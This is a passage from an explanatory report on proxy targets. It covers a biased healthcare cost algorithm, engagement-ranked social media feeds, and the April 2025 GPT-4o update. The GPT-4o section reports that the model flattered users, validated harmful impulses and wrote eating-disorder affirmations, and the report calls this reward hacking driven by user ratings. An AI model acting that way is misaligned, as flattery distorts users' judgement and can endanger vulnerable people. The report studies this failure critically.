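Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, though the new group accounted for less of the total spending. The group's racial make-up varied far more across the three predictors than their accuracy did. All three performed fairly similarly on the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them.

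The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

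Investigators can rarely apply the but-for test this cleanly, because after most failures nobody can rerun events with one factor changed. Here, the developer could rebuild the same product with a different label and measure the difference. Most of the measured bias went away, so the choice of label was a major cause of it.

The 84% figure needs some care because bias was measured by the number of chronic conditions, and the new model had an advantage on that measure since its label was itself partly a measure of health. That label also still included cost, which may account for some of the remaining bias.

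The effect on patients' health is also harder to estimate than the number of programme places affected. Although hospitals widely regard these programmes as effective, the researchers ruled out a large effect on patients' laboratory results and blood pressure within the same year. The study is strong evidence that hospitals were offering help to the wrong people, but it does not establish how much sicker anyone became because they missed out on a place.

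### Buyers, hospitals and unequal access

Perhaps cost was the right target for the people who were paying. The patients in the study were covered by contracts that, as Government Technology explains, pass financial risk from insurers to hospitals and doctors. A hospital that loses money when its patients receive expensive care has a reason to predict which patients will receive it. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost because they want to reduce total spending, not as a stand-in for health. On this reading, the algorithm predicted what its buyers wanted it to predict.

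The table gives a reason to doubt this. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about savings should therefore have looked for avoidable costs. The patients picked by the avoidable-cost predictor accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those picked by the total-cost predictor, and more of them were Black. Total cost was therefore a worse label than avoidable cost even for a buyer with no interest in fairness. The contracts probably do explain why nobody looked harder, because a product that predicts costs accurately seems good to a buyer who is worried about costs.

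UnitedHealth defended the model by saying that the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model had done what it was trained to do, in the sense that it scored well on its training target, but this did not answer the complaint that hospitals were using a prediction of cost to decide who needed care.

According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum called both the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use to select patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. If that is right, much of the fault lies in how the model was deployed, which can be checked.

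The cut-off itself was not the main trouble. In the simulation, removing the bias raised the Black share at every cut-off above the 50th percentile, so a hospital that moved its cut-off within that range would have changed the number of places without making the ranking fair. How doctors chose among the patients referred to them could have made more difference. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the people who actually enrolled with the people who would have enrolled under other rules:

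- Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black.
- The group that actually enrolled was 19.2% Black.
- Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions among those with similar scores would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black.

Optum was therefore right that a hospital could keep the cost score and still select patients much more fairly if it added a prediction of illness. But the company's statement also relied on doctors' expertise, which corrected very little of the bias in practice. The doctors may not be responsible for all of the remaining bias, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended.

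The figures also don't show which patients the doctors would have chosen without seeing a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always compare algorithms with human decisions (*Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms*, 2019). His team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education had found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people.

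Unequal access to care predated the algorithm and made cost a misleading measure of illness. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that an explanation centred on the model would probably identify cost as important but miss this history. There is evidence that the problem extended well beyond one company. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) trained their own care-management models on a nationally representative US survey, and those models also inherited the bias. Obermeyer testified to the Senate that poorer, rural and less-educated patients lose out in the same way, because they too get less care than they need.

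Unequal access to care was also a but-for cause of the harm, since cost would be a much fairer label if everyone with the same illnesses got the same care. That doesn't excuse the choice of label. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A developer can take that disparity into account when deciding what to predict, even though it can't repair the system.

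### Illness counts are a proxy too

The proposed repair has a similar problem, because a count of chronic conditions isn't a direct measure of illness either. The count comes from diagnosis codes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* points out that doctors and hospitals record these codes mainly for billing and sometimes get them wrong. A patient who never sees a doctor may have no diagnosis. The Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, although they were sicker, so their records probably miss more illness.

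If so, the study understates the disparity, and a model trained on diagnoses would keep part of the bias it was meant to remove. This weakens the case for treating the new label as the truth, but it doesn't justify using the old one. The laboratory results help somewhat, since a blood test measures the severity of diabetes more directly than a bill does, but they exist only for patients who had the test.

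The scheme rests on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, and even a perfect measure of illness would not show whether that is true. Someone in the last stages of a disease may gain little from extra appointments, while a less ill person who keeps running out of medication may gain a lot. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the people who would benefit most is harder than predicting need. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning the software with another variable is easy, but deciding which variable to use is hard.

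### What developers and researchers did about the label

Optum worked with the researchers on a better label so that a later version could include the improvements. Obermeyer helped without pay. The industry as a whole moved slowly, and in February 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He wanted public health programmes to use their buying power by paying only for tools whose developers are open about what the tools predict. If a product predicts cost, he argued, its developer should not be able to sell it as a measure of need.

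Some of Optum's competitors had already made different choices, or at least said they had. Arcadia responded to the study by pointing out that its score combines predicted cost with predictions of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. Milliman (2020) tested its models for racial bias with similar metrics. Those models leave out a patient's past costs so that unnecessary treatment won't inflate the scores.

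Developers can also remove inputs instead of changing the label, but researchers differ on how much this helps. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, which holds that a model predicting a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. The guide also suggests that race may be a useful input once the target is right. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) is more hopeful for developers who have only a proxy to train on. It compared simple and complex models that predicted medical cost, and judged them by how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some inputs could make the model both more accurate and fairer by that standard. This makes sense if the extra inputs mostly help a model predict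 the part of cost that reflects access to care. The two positions are compatible, because removing inputs can reduce a model's bias without eliminating it.

Researchers have also tried to catch bad labels earlier. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* gave developers a list of questions, including whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In September 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* described AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels before anyone builds a full product. With 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels that Obermeyer's team had tried. A hospital could feasibly run such a test, but someone must still think of the better label and have the data for it.

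### What regulators did

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule, but New York's regulators disagreed at the time. In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the heads of the state's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

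In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated the anti-discrimination rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to cover tools that support decisions about patients' care. Health-care providers had until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. By then, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made it unclear how far the department meant to enforce the rule, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rules in October 2025, but only where they extended to gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force.

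In July 2026, however, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under a separate law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Its Title VI rules had made organisations that receive HHS money answerable for practices that hit one racial group harder, even if nobody intended it. The department now enforces those rules only against intentional discrimination, although it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The change leaves out cases like the cost label, where the developer had excluded race from the inputs and Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent.

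HHS is also ending a disclosure requirement, introduced by its earlier HTI-1 rule, that developers of certified health-record software supply "model cards" for their predictive tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these cards to nutrition labels. The American Hospital Association asked HHS to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The final HTI-5 rule removes it from 28 December 2026, as National Law Review reports in *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Developers may still have duties under their contracts and anti-discrimination law.

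A model card alone probably would not have exposed the problem with the cost label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on how health researchers choose what to measure, argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. A card could have truthfully reported that the software predicted cost accurately for both Black and white patients, and a hospital would still have had to ask whether cost was what it wanted to know.

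## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A chatbot can influence its own score because the people it talks to also rate it, whereas software that predicts a patient's medical bills doesn't change those bills. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

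Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits the quirks of the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them.

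### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times in the model's first year. For each update, engineers tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. They first trained the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals measured things like whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. Engineers decided how much each signal counted.

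The April update changed OpenAI's use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of the training data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and put their savings into a weak business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the frank answer has a total score of 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the gushing one has 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The gushing answer scores higher when *w* is above one third.

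Suppose that two changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to users' approval. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the gushing answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong, which fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

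A rating also comes too early to measure some important effects of a response. The user in the example learns months later whether leaving the job was a mistake, and is unlikely to go back and change a thumbs-up. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the other one, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In this report's terms, the intended outcome was useful and honest help, users' approval was one of the proxy objectives, and the weighted mix of signals was the training target. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so earning reward by flattering users was a simple form of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with long-windedness because a model can produce either more easily than better reasoning.

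The effect of the thumbs ratings is less certain than many retellings suggest. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The developer of the health-care algorithm rebuilt its model with a different label and measured the difference, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining GPT-4o without the new reward.

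Independent evidence supports the idea that ratings can teach flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that all five leading AI assistants they studied were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks (summarised in Parris, 2026, *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*). In the human preference data they examined, people tended to favour answers that matched a user's views over accurate ones. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the April shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than the rest of the update.

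### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI's expert testers were less happy. These are experienced model designers who talk to each new version in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about a change in its tone and style, but none explicitly warned about sycophancy.

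No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though they also covered answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. An update that agreed too warmly with ordinary people could still pass these tests.

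The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because some experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was much weaker evidence than it looked. One of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating, and OpenAI had just added a reward based on those ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval will probably win it from test users too, whether or not it has become more helpful. The experts' judgement depended less on the ratings, but OpenAI overruled it.

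OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

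If OpenAI had withheld the update, the public would not have received it, whatever caused the flattery, so the decision to release it clearly passes the but-for test. The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings passes only if OpenAI's early diagnosis is right. OpenAI is always experimenting with new reward signals, and by its own account each one has quirks, so some versions will inevitably turn out badly. It relies on its release process to catch them, which is also a practical reason to regard the release as the more serious failure.

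The two failures were related, though. OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign of a good answer both when it trained the model and when it judged the results. A better reward would have helped, and so would a release test that could have shown this assumption to be wrong.

### What the promised fixes would have prevented

The most direct fix was to add tests for sycophancy to the release process. Such a test might have given OpenAI a measurement to weigh against the favourable trial in April, when it had only a few people's unease. But a test helps only if a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI already had some tests for hallucination and deception, and it used them more to track progress than to block releases.

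OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have been enough to delay the update. Experts will sometimes dislike a harmless change, so a company that stops whenever somebody feels uneasy will also hold back good updates. But for a product with hundreds of millions of users, a short delay to find out what the testers have noticed seems worthwhile.

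An extra trial with volunteers, which OpenAI called an "alpha" phase, might or might not have caught the problem. If the company had counted only the volunteers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it would have repeated its mistake. Written comments could have worked better, since ordinary users made the problem obvious within a weekend.

Other fixes addressed the training target. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should make it harder for a model to score well by pleasing users in the moment. But this measure may still reward flattery, because a person can be very satisfied with a chatbot that has confirmed their mistaken belief every day for months.

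Letting users choose among several personalities would not have prevented the April failure, because the fault was in the default personality. Adding personalities can also mean more training rewards to get wrong, as OpenAI found when the reward for its "Nerdy" personality encouraged goblin metaphors outside that personality. OpenAI had expected the April change to be subtle and did not announce it proactively. Better announcements would not have stopped the update, but they could have helped people recognise how their chatbot had changed.

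OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not prioritized the growing number of people who asked ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". No change to the reward would have corrected this oversight. Flattery about a school essay wastes some effort, but it is more dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine or cut off their family.

### How flattery affects judgement and trust

Experiments published since the update suggest that its good reception in the user trial was predictable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

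The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those who got a sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Each person got one of the two models at random, so the two groups should have been about equally right to begin with. Even if some people were in the right, and wanting to apologise isn't always a sign of good judgement, the sycophantic model made people surer of themselves without giving them better grounds for it. When users want advice about conflicts, then, they do seem to prefer a model that serves them worse, and a reward based on their ratings would push training towards such a model.

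*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in politics, based on three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and saw it as unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased. This suggests that asking users to report bias would be a poor way to detect flattery.

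In the same experiments, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because of the validation, but their opinions shifted because of the one-sided selection of facts. If that holds more generally, a developer could remove all the compliments and make a chatbot less pleasant but just as misleading. A release test would have to check which facts a model leaves out as well as how warm its tone is.

Both sets of experiments measured what people thought and intended after short exchanges. They are good evidence that flattery can distort ordinary judgement, but they can't establish what months of it would do to someone who is already unwell. Neither set tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

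### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users had conversations in a given week that clearly indicated possible suicidal thoughts or plans, according to Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*. NPR applied this rate to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages in a given week showed signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, calculates that this comes to 630,000 people and two million messages a week.

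These totals count people who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, though the figures are often cited as counts of its victims. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any week, and they may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill.

Comparing the same rates for the weeks before, during and after the April update would help estimate its effect, but OpenAI's two accounts don't include that comparison. Even this would miss effects that develop slowly, since the update was in use for only a few days.

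Hilbert argues that because no system yet tracks harms from AI, every report of harm should be read as a minimum, not a measurement. That is reasonable for reported injuries, but the harm caused by ChatGPT could be a small or a large part of what the percentages count. Even a small effect would matter. If flattery made matters worse for one in a thousand of the 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 630 people a week.

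### The lawsuits over deaths

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it. His parents allege that the chatbot became his "confidant and therapist" and encouraged him to kill himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also describes their claim that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

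OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam misused the product and broke its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, and that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

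The history OpenAI describes makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it does not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the death. A person can be at risk for years and still die because something made the risk worse. The chat logs cited in the company's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't judge whether the quoted passages are representative.

The April update played no part in Adam Raine's death, whatever part ChatGPT may have played. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, almost a year after OpenAI had withdrawn it. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months, and that it alerted nobody when he asked, 23 days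 before his death, about ending his life.

The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, make an allegation closer to sycophancy. They say that ChatGPT intensified the "paranoid delusions" of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg killed her and then himself in August 2025, over three months after the rollback.

These dates don't rule out the product as a cause of harm. If the families are right about how ChatGPT behaved, versions that OpenAI kept in service also agreed with users in harmful ways, and withdrawing one bad update did not end the problem. Many of the plaintiffs argue this. In the case of Joshua Enneking, Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing families, blames the rushed release of GPT-4o itself and its humanlike design.

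When plaintiffs asked to have the California cases handled together, they alleged design faults including "heightened sycophancy", a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a push to keep conversations going and round-the-clock availability. Most of these are product choices that have little to do with a reward for thumbs-up ratings. The alleged failure to interrupt dangerous conversations also has little to do with that reward and would be a fault in deployment.

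State governments have made a stronger claim about motive. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This argument resembles the complaint about social media feeds ranked by engagement.

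The April episode gives that claim only limited support. OpenAI did reward approval, and it looked at usage when it tested the model. But it withdrew the update within days, even though the trial had suggested that people liked it. A company that put engagement above everything else would have had less reason to do that. However, the flattery may have become embarrassing by then, and nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI itself.

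No court has yet decided in these cases whether ChatGPT's sycophancy caused a death. A San Francisco Superior Court judge ordered twelve of them to be coordinated in February 2026 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A federal judge ruled in April that a separate suit over the Connecticut deaths could go ahead alongside the state case, but the ruling concerned the overlap between the two suits, not whether the allegations were true (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026).

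OpenAI is also contesting the legal basis of such claims. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that, in suits over a 2025 mass shooting in Florida, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. However, a court had already treated a chatbot as a product in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The plaintiffs expect to obtain large amounts of internal data from OpenAI, which could show how much weight its engineers gave to users' approval and what they knew about the effects.

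## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies began training software on users' reactions long before chatbot developers did. When someone opens Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter), there are usually far more posts than they will read, so software ranks them. It relies mostly on *engagement*, meaning actions the platform can record, such as clicking, commenting, sharing and watching to the end.

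### How software orders a feed

The software first collects posts that a user might see, from accounts the user follows and often from strangers. For each post, trained models predict how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The models learn from labels, which here are records of what users did with earlier posts. The platform then multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

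score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Posts with higher scores generally appear nearer the top, though platforms also apply other rules, for example to avoid showing one author five times in a row.

Suppose the feed has to rank a friend's wedding photo and an angry post about a local politician. Under the old weights, a like counts for 1 and a long comment or reshare for 2. Under the new weights, a like still counts for 1, but a reshare counts for 5 and a long comment for 30.

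| | Chance of a like | Chance of a long comment | Chance of a reshare | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Angry post | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0.30 | 2.10 |

The wedding photo ranks first under the old weights and the angry post ranks first under the new ones, although the predictions are the same. Nobody retrained the prediction models, so an audit would find them exactly as accurate as before. The change was in the weights, which people at the company choose.

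Twitter published some of the weights it used to rank posts in 2023. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5, so one predicted reply added as much to a post's score as 27 predicted likes. A reply that the post's author then responded to counted for 75. Twitter also subtracted points for negative reactions, including 369 for a report. But few people report posts, and a reply earned the same points whether it was congratulations or an insult.

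### Facebook's new weights in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a new goal for its News Feed. Product teams would switch from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that connecting with people is good for well-being and that passively watching videos may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

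Facebook had no direct record of whether a conversation was meaningful, so it assigned points to interactions. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the system, drawing on internal documents. A like earned one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected.

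People comment at length when they are moved, amused or furious. According to the Journal, Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and politicians had noticed what the new feed favoured. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own.

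Facebook had a similar problem with emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021) that from 2017 Facebook counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

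These reports rest on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied before leaving Facebook. The documents are good evidence of what the company's researchers believed and told their managers, but weaker evidence of how much the 2018 weights contributed to public anger, because politics in many countries was getting more bitter anyway and Facebook never published a comparison with a feed that kept the old weights.

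### What experiments on feeds have found

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares engagement ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected the tweets that the ranking algorithm had put at the top of several hundred Twitter users' feeds, along with the most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

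Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the most recent political tweets. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the recent ones. Across all subjects, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Engagement is therefore some guide to what people want, but a poor one for political content.

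Like engagement, the preferences users state in a survey are a proxy. When the researchers reordered the tweets by those preferences, this reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, since people tended to rate tweets from their own side more highly.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested, without X's cooperation, whether the order of an X feed changes what people feel. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt about two points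 warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than those with an unaltered feed, and people who had seen more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare a two-point shift to roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States.

The result is striking for ten days, but it doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the researchers moved only one kind of post and a platform that changed its ranking weights would move every kind at once.

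A much larger experiment, which academics ran with Facebook's parent company, Meta, replaced the whole ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. The study covered more than 23,000 people on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility towards the other party measurably changed.

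Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the same period. The ordinary feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual while the researchers were using it for comparison, which might have hidden some of the harm it does at other times.

Turning an algorithm off may also change so little because users keep following the accounts it led them to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow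 conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. Neither switch significantly affected how hostile people felt towards the other party.

Together, these experiments make it likely that ranking by engagement shows people angrier political posts than they would choose, and that seeing many hostile posts affects their feelings. They give little support to the idea that switching to a chronological feed would calm people down within a few months. All of them studied adults and mostly measured politics, so they provide almost no evidence on whether feeds make teenagers depressed, which was the issue when a jury first considered the matter.

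### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., called Kaley in court, was 20 when a Los Angeles jury heard her case in early 2026. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, constantly compared herself with others, used beauty filters and ran to the bathroom at school to check her "likes", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as the defendants.

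Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers blamed the design of the apps instead. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts so that the reader never reaches the end, and autoplay starts the next video without the viewer choosing it. Recommendation algorithms select whatever is likely to keep that person watching. The lawyers argued that these features, along with others such as the beauty filters, made the apps defective in much the same way as a badly designed car, regardless of what anyone posted.

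On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* reports a 10–2 vote on every count after more than 40 hours of deliberation. The word "guilty" in that headline is wrong, because this was a civil case. The jury's decision was also narrower than a declaration that Instagram is a defective product. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jury found that Meta had been negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram, that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew or should have known that the app was likely to be dangerous for minors. It reached the same findings about YouTube, and it found that neither company had given adequate warnings.

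The jury awarded $3 million to compensate K.G.M. and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was 30%, or $1.8 million.

Meta's main defence was that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, notes some evidence that social media had helped her cope with trauma. YouTube's lawyers spent less time on her history and argued that YouTube is a video service, not social media.

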